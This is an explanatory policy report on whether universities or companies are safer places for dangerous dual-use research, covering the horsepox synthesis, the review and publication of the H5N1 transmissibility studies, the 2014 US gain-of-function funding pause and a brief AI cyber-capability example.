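# Is Academia a Safer Home for Dangerous Capability Research than Industry?

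## What does it mean to ask which sector is safer?

Dangerous capability research creates or reveals an ability that could cause large-scale harm if it escaped, or if someone stole or misused it. Universities, companies and government laboratories all do such work. Some people think it is safer in universities, where nobody has to make a profit from it. Others trust companies more, because they have tighter management and more money for security. Most of the recorded experience comes from research on pathogens, but there are now cases from artificial intelligence too.

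In a biological example, scientists at the University of Alberta recreated horsepox virus, which experts had thought extinct for decades. The money came from Tonix Pharmaceuticals, a US company that hoped to turn the virus into a safer smallpox vaccine. Horsepox virus is a close relative of the virus that causes smallpox, so the work was also relevant to whether someone could bring smallpox back. The AI example dates from April 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. Anthropic explained that the model's strength in security came from its general skill with code. The definition above therefore covers abilities that research reveals as well as those it sets out to create.

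Both are dual-use research, meaning research whose results could be used for good or harm. A model that finds a flaw can help people fix it or exploit it.

Gain-of-function research is a narrower and more disputed term. In the broad sense it covers any work that gives an organism a new or stronger trait, which includes a large part of ordinary biology. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), the term entered public debate in 2011 over two studies of H5N1 bird flu, and US policy has since used it for work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The official wording has kept changing. *High Risk Research* (2026), from Congress's Government Accountability Office, used "gain-of-function research of concern" for research that changes a microorganism's traits in ways that could increase illness or death in humans. Since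 July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) has barred federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", a category that also covers threats to animals, plants and the economy. The number of accidents counted in "gain-of-function research" will therefore depend on the definition used.

Biosafety means preventing accidental exposure to biological agents or their accidental release. Biosecurity means preventing theft, misuse or deliberate release of those agents and of related information. A laboratory with excellent air filters but careless staff vetting has good biosafety and poor biosecurity.

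The United States grades laboratory protection in four containment levels, each adding to the one below. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) describes them roughly as follows.

| Level | Suitable work | Typical protection |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Well-understood agents that do not consistently make healthy adults ill | Open benches and standard good practice |
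| BSL-2 | Agents that cause human disease and pose a moderate hazard | Staff with pathogen training, restricted access during work, safety cabinets for procedures that may create splashes or aerosols |
| BSL-3 | Agents that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled | Special engineering and design features |
| BSL-4 | Dangerous and exotic agents, often fatal, for which there may be no vaccine or treatment | Extensive specialist training and tightly controlled access |

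The institution that does the work chooses the level itself, after a risk assessment and in consultation with the lead scientist.

### Place, payer and rules

The word "sector" conflates where people do the work, who pays for it and which rules apply. The horsepox project was academic by location but commercial by funding, since researchers at a Canadian university did the work and Tonix, an American company, paid for it. The biosecurity scholar Gregory Koblentz (2018) pointed out in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales* that neither country's system for overseeing dual-use research covered the project at the time. US oversight applied to institutions in the United States that received federal money for life sciences research, and Tonix received none.

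Noyce and Evans, who did the experiments, objected to the suggestion that they had bypassed regulation. In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018), they replied that they had obtained every approval their institution required, commissioned a legal review and informed the World Health Organization of their interest. Four Canadian federal agencies also evaluated the paper describing the experiments. Both accounts can be true. The agencies reviewed the paper because the scientists asked them to, which is to the scientists' credit, but a less careful team could have skipped that step. Their review also came after the experiments, too late to affect whether they were done.

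Whether the horsepox project counts for or against academia depends on how projects are classified. It belongs under universities if they are sorted by where the work was done, but under industry if they are sorted by sponsor, which was Tonix. Authorship doesn't settle the question either, because Tonix's chief executive co-authored the scientific paper.

Large sums of money move between academia and industry in both directions. US universities spent $117.7 billion on research and development in fiscal year 2024, according to *Universities Report 8.1% Growth in R&D Expenditures in FY 2024* (2026), from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, a US government agency. The federal government paid 55% of that and businesses paid $6.4 billion, or 5.4%. In the life sciences the business share was slightly higher, at about 6.4%. These shares are averages over all research, most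 of it harmless, so they don't show who pays for the few dangerous projects.

Government laboratories are neither academic nor industrial, and they are too big to leave out of the comparison. NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* reports that the federal government funded $142 billion of research and development that year, in constant 2017 dollars. Of that, $61 billion went to the government's own laboratories and to research centers that it finances, $44 billion to universities, and $27 billion to businesses. Universities manage some of the federally financed centers, which blurs the categories further. A government laboratory has no shareholders, but it may work in secret and answer to a defense ministry, so evidence about it cannot simply be grouped with evidence about universities as "non-profit."

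Rules divide the field in another way, because some bind everyone and others bind only institutions that accept public money. The main American example of the first kind covers select agents, which are pathogens and toxins whose possession US law regulates regardless of who holds them or who funds the work. In 2022, 234 entities were registered to hold them, and federal, commercial, academic and private operators all ran high-containment laboratories under the select agent program. Many other rules are conditions of funding, and these can extend well beyond the funded project. For example, the safety guidelines of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, can apply to a whole institution, including experiments that NIH does not fund. A company-sponsored experiment at an American university may therefore fall under rules that would not apply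 in the company's own laboratory, although a company that takes a federal grant is bound by the grant's conditions. Research covered by neither law nor funding conditions is left to self-governance.

If universities turned out to have fewer accidents than companies, the cause might be something about universities themselves or the conditions on their grants. If it were the grant conditions, a legislature could get the same benefit by imposing them on companies, without moving any research.

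### The two cases

The strongest case for academia is that several people who gain little from a project review it before it starts. A professor who wants a federal grant has to persuade agency staff and other scientists that the experiment answers a worthwhile question. Koblentz calls this peer review the first line of defense against risky research, and a private sponsor can skip it. The university will also have an institutional biosafety committee (IBC), which reviews the safety of its biological research. *Virology under the Microscope* explains that NIH requires these committees to approve work that genetically manipulates pathogens and to include members of the local community. Unlike a grant panel, a company that has spent its investors' money on a new capability has a reason to continue.

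Openness strengthens the case for academia. Since 1985, US policy has been to leave the products of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible, according to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017). Outsiders can read what a university laboratory did and object to it. Journalists have also used freedom-of-information law to get biosafety records from federal agencies, although an agency doesn't have to obtain records that only the researchers hold. Public funders eventually answer to elected politicians, who can stop the money.

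The case for industry depends more on what happens after the work begins. A company's executives can order every team to stop, impose one training standard and put a single department in charge of security, whereas a university is closer to a federation of laboratories whose heads raise their own funds. The Congressional Research Service noted that research institutions' programs for managing biological risk vary widely with their expertise, resources and local norms. A rich company can also pay for guards, background checks and computer security on a scale that few academic departments could justify.

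Liability gives companies another reason to be careful, since a serious accident could bring lawsuits and wipe out the firm's value. But a firm cannot lose more than it owns, so an accident that kills millions may cost it no more than one that kills thousands. Liability is therefore probably a weaker incentive than it first appears for preventing the very largest harms, which are the ones at issue here.

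Companies also feel less pressure to publish. The Alberta team published its work, and Tom Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, argued that publication lowered the technical hurdles to making smallpox virus. Anthropic opened its model to selected partners and said, in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Such restraint seems rare in academia. The National Academies reported in 2017 that no federal department had recorded any voluntary redactions under the 2012 dual-use policy. But Anthropic chose to limit access, and another company might not. A company that can withhold dangerous results can also keep quiet about an accident.

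### Breaking the risk into parts

The two cases mostly talk past each other. Peer review affects whether a project happens at all, security budgets affect theft, and openness affects what strangers can do with the results. A simple formula keeps these apart:

$$R = N \times (A + T + P) \times C$$

$R$ is the expected harm from a sector's dangerous research over some period, and $N$ is its number of such projects. For each project, $A$ is the chance of a harmful accident, $T$ is the chance that theft or deliberate misuse of the materials leads to harm, and $P$ is the chance that someone uses what the project published to do harm. $C$ is the size of the harm if one of these happens. Adding the chances is accurate enough when they are small. A fuller version would give each route to harm its own $C$, because an escaped virus and a stolen AI model do damage in different ways.

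A sector can be safer on one kind of risk but more dangerous overall, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a university project has a 0.1% chance of a harmful accident, a 0.1% chance of harmful theft and a 0.4% chance that its publications help someone do harm. For a company project, suppose the chances are 0.3%, 0.1% and 0.05%. The company project is three times as likely to have a harmful accident, but the university project's total risk is a third higher, at 0.6% compared with 0.45%.

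Suppose that universities run 10 such projects and companies run 20, because no grant panel turned down any of the companies' projects. The expected number of harmful events is 0.06 for universities and 0.09 for companies, so the ranking reverses. It could reverse again if one sector did more dangerous research and so had a larger $C$.

So "safer" has at least two meanings. Someone deciding where to place a particular project needs to know the risk per project, while a government deciding how much of this research to allow, and where, needs to know the total risk. That total has to cover every sector because projects can move between them. Koblentz worried that exempting privately funded research from oversight would encourage scientists with the riskiest ideas to seek private funding. Stricter university review would then lower $N$ for universities and raise it for companies, improving academia's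 record without making the world safer.

The formula leaves out benefits, so a sector that did no research would get a perfect score. The size of those benefits is disputed. GAO found that gain-of-function research of concern had advanced knowledge of how pathogens infect people, but that there was no broad agreement on how far it had led directly to vaccines or treatments.

### What evidence would settle it

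The cleanest test would be to assign a few hundred comparable projects at random to universities or companies and count the harm. No experiment does this, and it is hard to imagine one that would. Instead, each sector chooses or attracts its own work. If universities take on riskier experiments while companies mostly test vaccines, universities will have worse accidents even if they are more careful.

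Short of that, the most useful evidence would be the rates of accidents and thefts per project or per hour worked, for similar agents at the same containment level, with all sectors under the same reporting duty. Without a common duty, the sector that reports more honestly looks more dangerous. The select agent program comes closest to a common duty because it binds all sectors and requires registered laboratories to report theft, loss and release, but it covers only listed agents. Researchers would also need to know how many projects each sector refused or abandoned, and whether anybody had misused a published result.

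Much of this information does not exist, and the gap is widest for private work. A 2023 study by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, cited by the Congressional Research Service, estimated that roughly a quarter of US research on human pathogens may take place in the private sector. It is unclear how much of that would count as high-risk. GAO has repeatedly recommended that a single federal body assess the combined risk of research on dangerous pathogens, including privately funded work, but by December 2025 the government had not acted on the advice. The US government's 2026 policy should help a little. It will require institutions that take federal life-science money to report their privately funded gain-of-function work each year, but it will not cover companies that take no such money.

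When a government restricts one kind of funding and leaves another alone, researchers can also study whether the work stops, moves or carries on more carefully. This can provide some evidence about $N$ and perhaps about $A$. It provides very little about $C$, because the disasters people fear most have happened rarely or never, and estimates of their size rest on models and judgment whichever sector did the research.

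## How were the H5N1 transmissibility studies approved, reviewed and published?

H5N1 bird flu began infecting people in 1997, when an outbreak in China made 18 people ill and killed six. By February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2013). Nearly all of those people had been in close contact with infected poultry. The virus seldom passed between people, and scientists did not know whether it could ever do so easily.

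Two university groups took up that question with NIH funding, one led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Both found that their altered viruses spread between ferrets through the air. Flu researchers often use ferrets as stand-ins for people, so the result suggested that a human pandemic of H5N1 was possible. The projects went through much of the review that the case for academia relies on, so they are a useful test of what that review catches.

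### Review before the experiments

In September 2006 the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), a part of NIH, asked 35 advisers to help set its priorities for flu research. They came from universities, government and international agencies, nongovernmental organizations, and vaccine and drug manufacturers (NIAID, 2009), so industry had some say in the agenda too. The panel called for experiments on how bird flu might come to spread between people, and NIH soon commissioned several, including Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. Robert Webster, a virologist on the panel, later said that it had looked closely at biosafety but that dual-use concerns "didn't really surface" (*Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, Scientific American, 2012, first published in *Nature*).

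The panel could have advised against the experiments or asked for a plan for handling the results. It had a checklist available from 2004, when a National Academies committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved close scrutiny. Paul Keim was acting chair of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on dual-use research, when the papers came to light. He thought the H5N1 projects matched at least two items on the list.

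NIH had more direct power than the panel, since it could refuse funding or attach conditions to it. Murdock and Koepsell (2014), in *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, analysed NIH's contract with Erasmus as a principal–agent problem. A funder hires a specialist for knowledge it lacks, so it can never fully check the work. NIH and Fouchier both wanted better preparation for a pandemic but differed on how to communicate the results. Murdock and Koepsell argued that NIH could have avoided some of the later trouble by thinking harder about dual use or by making Fouchier spell out the possible outcomes. Fouchier's department had been considering research on the transmissibility of bird flu since 1997, so NIH was paying for something the laboratory already wanted to do.

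Safety did get serious attention. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch political scientist who helped draw up his country's biosecurity code for researchers, described the process in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). Erasmus had to upgrade its laboratory from BSL-3 to an enhanced version of that level, and the NIH funding added American rules to the Dutch ones. Nobody told Fouchier that he had broken any of them. Van der Bruggen also said that reviewers had dealt with biosecurity at this stage. That seems to contradict Webster and Keim, but he distinguished the security of the laboratory, which the early reviews covered, from what he called informational biosecurity, meaning control over what outsiders can learn from the results.

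The US select agent program had the same limitation. Its inspections and biosecurity reviews covered the research, according to NSABB, but their purpose was to contain the virus and prevent unauthorized access to it.

Fouchier had sat on the advisory board for the Dutch code of conduct, adopted in 2007, and van der Bruggen said that Fouchier used the code when he started the project. Fouchier concluded that the work was compatible with it. Van der Bruggen thought that people who found this strange misunderstood what a code is for. In his view, a code makes scientists think about misuse but doesn't tell them whether a particular experiment is acceptable. If he is right, a conscientious scientist can follow the code and still approve his own project.

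Universities were supposed to be another safeguard. In 2007 NSABB had recommended that scientists watch for dual-use problems in their own and their colleagues' projects, perhaps with help from their biosafety committees. At a workshop summarized in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), Ann Arvin, Stanford's dean of research, said that these committees had no training in estimating future threats and that the local expert was often the person proposing the experiment. The federal government had also not turned the 2007 advice into policy. According to *Nature*'s reconstruction, scientists had resisted new procedures they considered cumbersome.

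Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge and NSABB member, had no doubt in *H5N1* (2014) that somebody should have raised biosecurity concerns much earlier. She thought scientists and funders should have considered them during the design, execution and review of the work. But the Congressional Research Service found that NIH did not know the results were dual-use until the groups submitted their papers.

### The first verdict

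Fouchier announced his results at a flu conference in Malta in September 2011, and said that somebody had talked him into doing something "really, really stupid." In an account excerpted in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Restricted Data on Influenza H5N1 Virus Transmission* (2012), his group said it had consulted NIAID staff before going public. He submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

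The attempt to publish the papers triggered their referral to NSABB, though accounts of how they reached the board differ slightly. Fouchier's group wrote that *Science* had carried out its own biosecurity review and that the manuscript had gone separately to the board. Ehrlich traced the referral to the White House's national security staff, who saw the manuscripts and took their concerns to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department.

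Eight NSABB members began receiving the manuscripts by courier on 12 October 2011, with orders to destroy them after review. The rest of the board soon joined them. After more than five weeks, hundreds of emails and over 24 hours of conference calls, the members agreed unanimously on 21 November that the journals should publish the conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. NIH announced the advice on 20 December. The board had never recommended such a restriction. In 2005 it had supported full publication of two papers on reconstructing the 1918 pandemic flu virus, a decision that Keim later partly regretted because of its influence on policy.

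The board's members said that the potential harm of publishing in full was unusually large and exceeded the benefits. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, was at first uneasy about withholding anything, but he came to think that the experiments were too easy to repeat. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* (2024), the board worried mainly about deliberate misuse and, at least at first, only secondarily about accidents at other laboratories repeating the work.

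HHS passed the board's advice on to the authors and editors, who were free to ignore it. HHS had no authority over the journals and had once failed to persuade a journal not to publish a paper. Both journals still held the papers back, probably partly because of informal pressure. Michael Tu, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, pointed out in 2012 that NIH funding left researchers and journals with little leverage to reject the board's recommendations.

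NSABB wanted approved scientists and health officials to see the missing details, but no system existed for sharing them. Tu argued that under US policy, the government should either leave fundamental research open or classify it, whereas the board had proposed something in between.

### The reversal

In February 2012 WHO brought 22 people to Geneva to discuss the papers. They read the full and redacted versions under tight security and agreed that redaction would not work. They saw no quick way to share the details confidentially with everyone who needed them, and they thought knowledgeable scientists could work out what was missing. They preferred full publication, after a review of the safety and security questions and an effort to explain the research to the public. Most attendees were academic flu researchers, which may help explain why they disagreed with NSABB.

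When NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March, it had revised manuscripts from both groups, unpublished data on the virus in the field and a classified security briefing. The members voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's, with some scientific clarifications. The board's findings, reprinted by the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, describe the disagreement over Fouchier's paper.

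| Issue | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term misuse | The paper did not appear to enable it | The paper would enable it immediately and directly |
| The altered virus | Did not appear to be both highly dangerous and airborne | Appeared to be both |
| Help for surveillance | Likely, and new field data strengthened the case | Unlikely to be fully realized soon |
| International cooperation | Withholding the data could damage it | Essential, but no reason to publish this paper |

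The second row is the most troubling, because the two sides disagreed about a fact despite having the same evidence. Fouchier's public statements had not helped. In *Science versus Spin* (2012), the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman traced how Fouchier first stressed the danger of his virus and then, from February 2012, played it down. That change is on record, but Sandman was guessing when he inferred that Fouchier wanted attention at first and calm later. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who voted against publication, saw nothing in the revised paper that made the virus look less dangerous. Keim said that even the 12 who voted in favor were uneasy about the uncertainty.

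By then, the board also had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Francis Collins, the director of NIH, told members that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up selective access quickly. Holding details back could also upset a 2011 agreement under which countries share flu samples in return for a share of the benefits. The board never said how much each consideration counted, but after the vote, Keim and several other members still thought selective access was the best option. This suggests that losing that option mattered as much as the new evidence.

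Another board member, the public-health researcher Michael Osterholm, complained in a letter that the presentations had been one-sided and designed to favor publication. The NIH official who ran the board disagreed. NIH managed NSABB, had paid for the experiments and funded many of the board's scientists. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who voted to publish both papers, admitted that he had thought about the risk of offending his funder, but said he had followed his conscience. Anthony Fauci, NIAID's director, called the idea of retaliation "preposterous." There is no evidence that the conflict of interest changed a vote, but Ehrlich was concerned enough about it to propose replacing the board with a presidential commission that would have its own staff and budget and would limit the funding agency's part in discussions of research it had paid for.

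HHS accepted the new advice on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier needed his government's permission before he could send his paper to *Science*. The Dutch authorities treated the manuscript as an export under European Union rules against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The rules cover technical information as well as goods, and breaking them could have brought Fouchier up to six years in prison. He saw the demand as censorship and considered publishing without a licence, but he applied for one on 24 April 2012, according to GBH's *bird flu scientist has applied for permit to export research* (2012). He received it three days later. The minister weighed freedom of research, health and safety, and took NSABB's new advice into account, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch officials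 approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012).

Erasmus went to court over the principle. The EU rules exempt basic scientific research, and Fouchier argued that his work qualified because he was trying to understand how the virus becomes transmissible. In September 2013 a district court disagreed, holding that making H5N1 airborne was "a practical goal" and that scientists could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013). The best public defense of the experiments was that they would help with vaccines and surveillance, but emphasizing those uses made the work look less like basic research. Van der Bruggen noticed the same inconsistency in what Fouchier said at different times.

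An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the judgment in July 2015, but only on procedural grounds. The court held that Erasmus had no reason to sue because it had received its licence. The judges did not decide whether the work was basic research or whether the government had been entitled to require a licence. Van der Bruggen said the common view afterwards was that researchers still had to apply for a licence.

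The export licence was the only step with legal force, and it was poorly suited to the job. The Dutch government invoked it after the experiments were over and Fouchier had described his results to an audience in Malta. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences had recommended a permanent commission that scientists could consult at any point in a project, but in October 2014 the government decided that its existing offices had enough expertise. Van der Bruggen objected that those offices, as part of the government, were not independent, and that dual use involved more than exports.

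### The researchers' pause

On 20 January 2012, a month after NIH announced NSABB's first advice, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues said they would pause research likely to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals for 60 days, along with experiments on the viruses that could already spread between ferrets. NIH and other US agencies said they would abide by the pause. The scientists defended their research as safe and important, but acknowledged the "intense public debate" and wanted time to look for solutions. They extended the pause several times and ended it in January 2013 (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

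Many scientists compared the pause to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists drafted their own rules for recombinant DNA, then a new technology. The comparison is somewhat generous to the flu researchers, because concerned scientists had convened Asilomar themselves, whereas Fouchier and his colleagues paused after the argument about their papers had become international news. Still, no law required the pause, and 39 competitors agreed to give up part of their work for what turned out to be a year.

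They also decided when the pause would end. Three leading flu researchers called for the work to resume because, they said, some countries had met the conditions and others nearly had. In the United States, HHS issued its new framework for funding such experiments on 21 February 2013, several weeks after the pause had ended. The framework required a review above the level of the funding agency, and one of its conditions was that there be no safer way to answer the question. Fouchier, meanwhile, continued his studies with European Union money. According to Murdock and Koepsell, he said that he "would not be silenced by the Americans anymore." A funder's conditions have limited force over a scientist who can find another funder, even when both funders are public. In October 2014, the US government attempted the same kind of control more broadly with its own funding pause.

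### Was the knowledge worth the risk?

The defenders' best argument was that nobody had known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, and the experiments showed that it could. Governments needed to know this to decide whether to prepare for it or spend their money on other threats. Fauci, Collins and a colleague argued in *A flu virus risk worth taking* (2011) that the data would help people prepare for flu. The WHO group hoped that the results would improve surveillance of wild viruses and might help with vaccines. NSABB's members partly agreed. Even when they wanted the details withheld, they called the basic finding very important and wanted people to know it.

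That concession points to a gap in the case for full publication. The warning was in the conclusion, which NSABB had always been willing to release, so publishing the methods and genetic details had to be justified by their value for surveillance, where the evidence was weaker. The board's minority said that existing monitoring was badly equipped to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread, and that a virus in nature might evolve differently from the one in the laboratory. Watching for the laboratory version could then distract people from the one emerging in nature. Kawaoka thought it more important to look for the traits that make a virus dangerous than for particular genetic changes. If he was right, a published list of changes was less useful than some defenders of publication claimed, although researchers might still need it to understand the traits.

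Neither side could reliably estimate the likelihood of what it feared. The WHO group accepted that the studies did not estimate how likely the virus was to change in this way in nature. Nobody could say how likely a laboratory accident or an attack was either, and experts who agreed that both risks existed disagreed about which was bigger. Some critics thought the experiments were too dangerous to do, because an escaped virus might cause the pandemic that the research was supposed to help prevent. Defenders could point out that the WHO group had found no safety breaches in the storage of the altered viruses. Kawaoka's laboratory did have incidents in later years, however.

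The disagreement continues. *Pandemic risk stemming from the bovine H5N1 outbreak* (2025) repeated the defenders' case after H5N1 had spread among cattle. It argued that scientists need to study viruses that could easily evolve from those now circulating, and that cautious regulation and public hostility were hindering them.

### How much of the control was academic?

University scientists did the experiments, reviewed them for the journals and argued on both sides about publication. Academics were also among the overseers. Of the 22 NSABB members who signed the public explanation of its first advice, 16 gave a university or medical school as their address. Some people in the profession could see the danger, but no one had to consult them before the work started.

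The reviews before funding dealt with accidents and theft, the $A$ and $T$ of the earlier formula. The risk from publication, $P$, got its first thorough review when the papers were finished, after most of the decisions that affect risk had been made. NSABB could still influence $P$ then, but the viruses were already in the freezer. Peer review also did little to reduce $N$, the number of dangerous projects, because the experts had asked for these experiments. Grant panels are good at turning down work that isn't worth doing, but this work got funded because it looked very much worth doing.

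In March 2012, while NSABB was meeting, the White House released a policy that moved review earlier by requiring agencies to check the research they fund for dual-use risks. Epstein concluded that the policy would have caught the H5N1 projects at the proposal stage. When NIH first applied the policy, it found 785 projects using the listed pathogens and toxins and classed ten as dual-use research of concern, seven of them on flu. Keim complained that the policy still did not require a review by people with no stake in the work.

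Academic openness probably contributed a good deal to that change. Fouchier wanted to publish, so he described his work at a conference, which allowed reporters, security officials and members of Congress to react. The same openness would also have made the methods available to anyone who wanted to misuse them. If a company had made the same virus and kept quiet, outsiders might never have learned of it.

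No company is known to have run comparable experiments. This is weak evidence about companies, because one that funded such work itself would have had no journal to satisfy and perhaps no reason to announce it. A company working under an NIH contract might have faced the same expert panel and the same gap in dual-use review. The H5N1 case is therefore good evidence of how public funders and journals handled a dangerous project before 2012, but it can't show whether a company would have handled it better.

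## What did the 2014 US funding pause achieve?

On 17 October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments likely to make certain viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. The pause covered influenza viruses and the coronaviruses that cause severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) and Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS). Officials expected it to last less than a year, but it lasted more than three.

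The flu researchers had chosen when to stop and resume their work in 2012, but in 2014 their funder decided, which makes the pause a good test of how much control a funder has over academic science. It is harder to tell whether that control made anyone safer.

### Accidents at federal laboratories

The immediate cause of the pause was a series of safety lapses at the government's own laboratories, which Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* describes. In June 2014, dozens of staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, may have been exposed to anthrax. On 1 July, six vials of smallpox virus were found in an unsecured storage room on NIH's campus. News then broke that CDC had accidentally shipped out a dangerous flu virus.

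That July about 20 people, most of them academics, met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to discuss laboratory safety. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, was one of the organizers. He had argued in a paper that year that experiments with enhanced viruses carried a small but real risk of starting a pandemic, and some prominent virologists had replied that he misread the data on laboratory infections. Some attendees wanted a moratorium, but others thought that was too hostile to experiments, so the group called instead for an assessment of risks and benefits. Hundreds of scientists signed the group's statement, and hundreds signed a rival one, organized by the Columbia virologist Vincent Racaniello, that expressed confidence in existing safety standards.

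None of the summer's accidents involved gain-of-function experiments, according to NSABB's *Meeting Summary* (2016), and none happened at a university. The government responded to accidents in its own buildings by restricting a different kind of work, much of it done elsewhere. The restriction still made some sense, because if CDC could lose track of a dangerous virus, a university's assurances about its own laboratory deserved less trust, and an escape would be far more serious if researchers had made the virus more transmissible. But the accidents were not evidence that universities were better or worse than anyone else at containing viruses.

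### What stopped, and for whom

The rules covered any experiment that could "reasonably" be expected to make an influenza virus, even a mild strain, more harmful or transmissible. They left out computer modeling, work on isolated genes and most testing of natural viruses. The head of a funding agency could make an exception for research that was urgently needed for public health or national security.

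Published counts of the projects affected by the pause differ. In November 2014 the U.S. Government (2014) said that NIH had initially identified 18 projects that might be affected, and the Congressional Research Service found that NIH had sent 18 letters to 14 institutions. The number was provisional because NIH was still discussing the details with the scientists. According to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*, NIH director Francis Collins said when the pause ended that it had stopped 21 projects and that 10 of them had later received exemptions. By his figures, 11 remained on hold.

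Within two months of the pause, NIH had let about a third of the paused projects resume. By mid-December 2014 it had exempted five MERS studies and two flu studies, and it had not yet refused a request (CIDRAP, *News Scan for Dec 18, 2014*, 2014). The MERS researchers wanted to adapt the virus to make mice ill so that they could test vaccines and drugs in them (KPBS, 2014).

The government's power over a project depended on whether it funded the work by contract or by grant. It stopped contract work outright. Scientists with grants were only asked to pause work already under way, but NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) ruled out continuation funding as well as new awards, so a laboratory that carried on would not get its next instalment. NIH also offered to redirect projects to experiments outside the pause. That probably made it easier to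 comply, since a professor could give up one line of work without losing the whole grant.

For researchers without federal money, the pause was only a request. The U.S. Government (2014) said it would "encourage" them to join voluntarily, but it set no penalty for continuing and no duty to report. It is therefore impossible to say how many private projects stopped, or whether any existed. The pause could not compel an American company spending its own money, but it did hold up work at a Dutch university, where Fouchier had to shelve flu proposals that had been approved before it began.

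Gerald Epstein, then at the Department of Homeland Security, called this kind of control a "funding hook" at a March 2016 symposium summarized in the National Academies' *Issues for U.S. Policy* (2016). He thought it could also influence people who didn't take the money, because many laboratories follow NIH's safety guidance voluntarily. But Michael Callahan, of Massachusetts General Hospital, told the same meeting that commercial gain-of-function research was already going on around the world, outside American and European rules.

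NIH also decided which of the projects it funded fell under the pause. In 2014 it funded a study of bat coronaviruses by the EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit organization, with experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Some critics argue that the pause should have covered this study. Others say that the study did not enhance transmissibility, and NIH reportedly concluded that it met neither the criteria of the pause nor those of the framework that followed. Whatever the origin of COVID-19, which remains disputed, NIH was interpreting a restriction on a project it had chosen to fund.

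### The risk and benefit study

The government asked NSABB to recommend a lasting policy, and NIH hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to supply the evidence. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016), by Gryphon's principal investigator, describes an eight-month, three-part study of laboratory accidents, deliberate misuse and benefits. The finished assessment ran to about 1,000 pages.

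For accidents, Gryphon estimated how the risk would change if a laboratory worked with an enhanced virus instead of a natural one. It could not estimate the starting risk because there was too little data on how often accidents happen. The NSABB Working Group's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) praised the study as thorough but explained why this gap was serious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that work on a natural virus has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of starting a pandemic. A tenfold increase would make it one in 100 million. If the starting chance were one in 10,000, doubling it would make it one in 5,000, which is far worse.

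The result also depended on which natural virus Gryphon chose for comparison. Gryphon first compared enhanced pandemic flu strains with the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, reasoning that society must accept that level of risk because it permits research on the virus. Compared with such a dangerous virus, almost any modified strain adds little risk. The working group pointed out that a comparison with a milder virus could have exaggerated the danger.

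The study's assessment of benefits was entirely qualitative, though it identified some that seemed to require gain-of-function work. The study therefore could not calculate whether the benefits outweighed the risks. It also could not compare universities with companies, because it covered only the types of laboratory that the federal government usually funds.

### NSABB's advice and the 2017 framework

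On 24 May 2016 NSABB voted unanimously to send the government seven recommendations. The board thought that only a small part of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight: work likely to produce a pathogen that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. It recommended that such proposals go through an additional review before anyone funded them. The board proposed eight principles for judging each case, and chose not to list forbidden experiments. One principle, also found in HHS's 2013 framework, was that there be no safer way to answer the scientific question.

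In its fifth recommendation, the board urged the government to consider ways of overseeing all such research in the United States or by American companies, including the privately funded work that the pause had not covered. Members thought it inconsistent to supervise dangerous experiments only when they used public money. Epstein, who was by then coordinating the policy for the White House, warned that some of the board's ideas would be easier to turn into policy than others.

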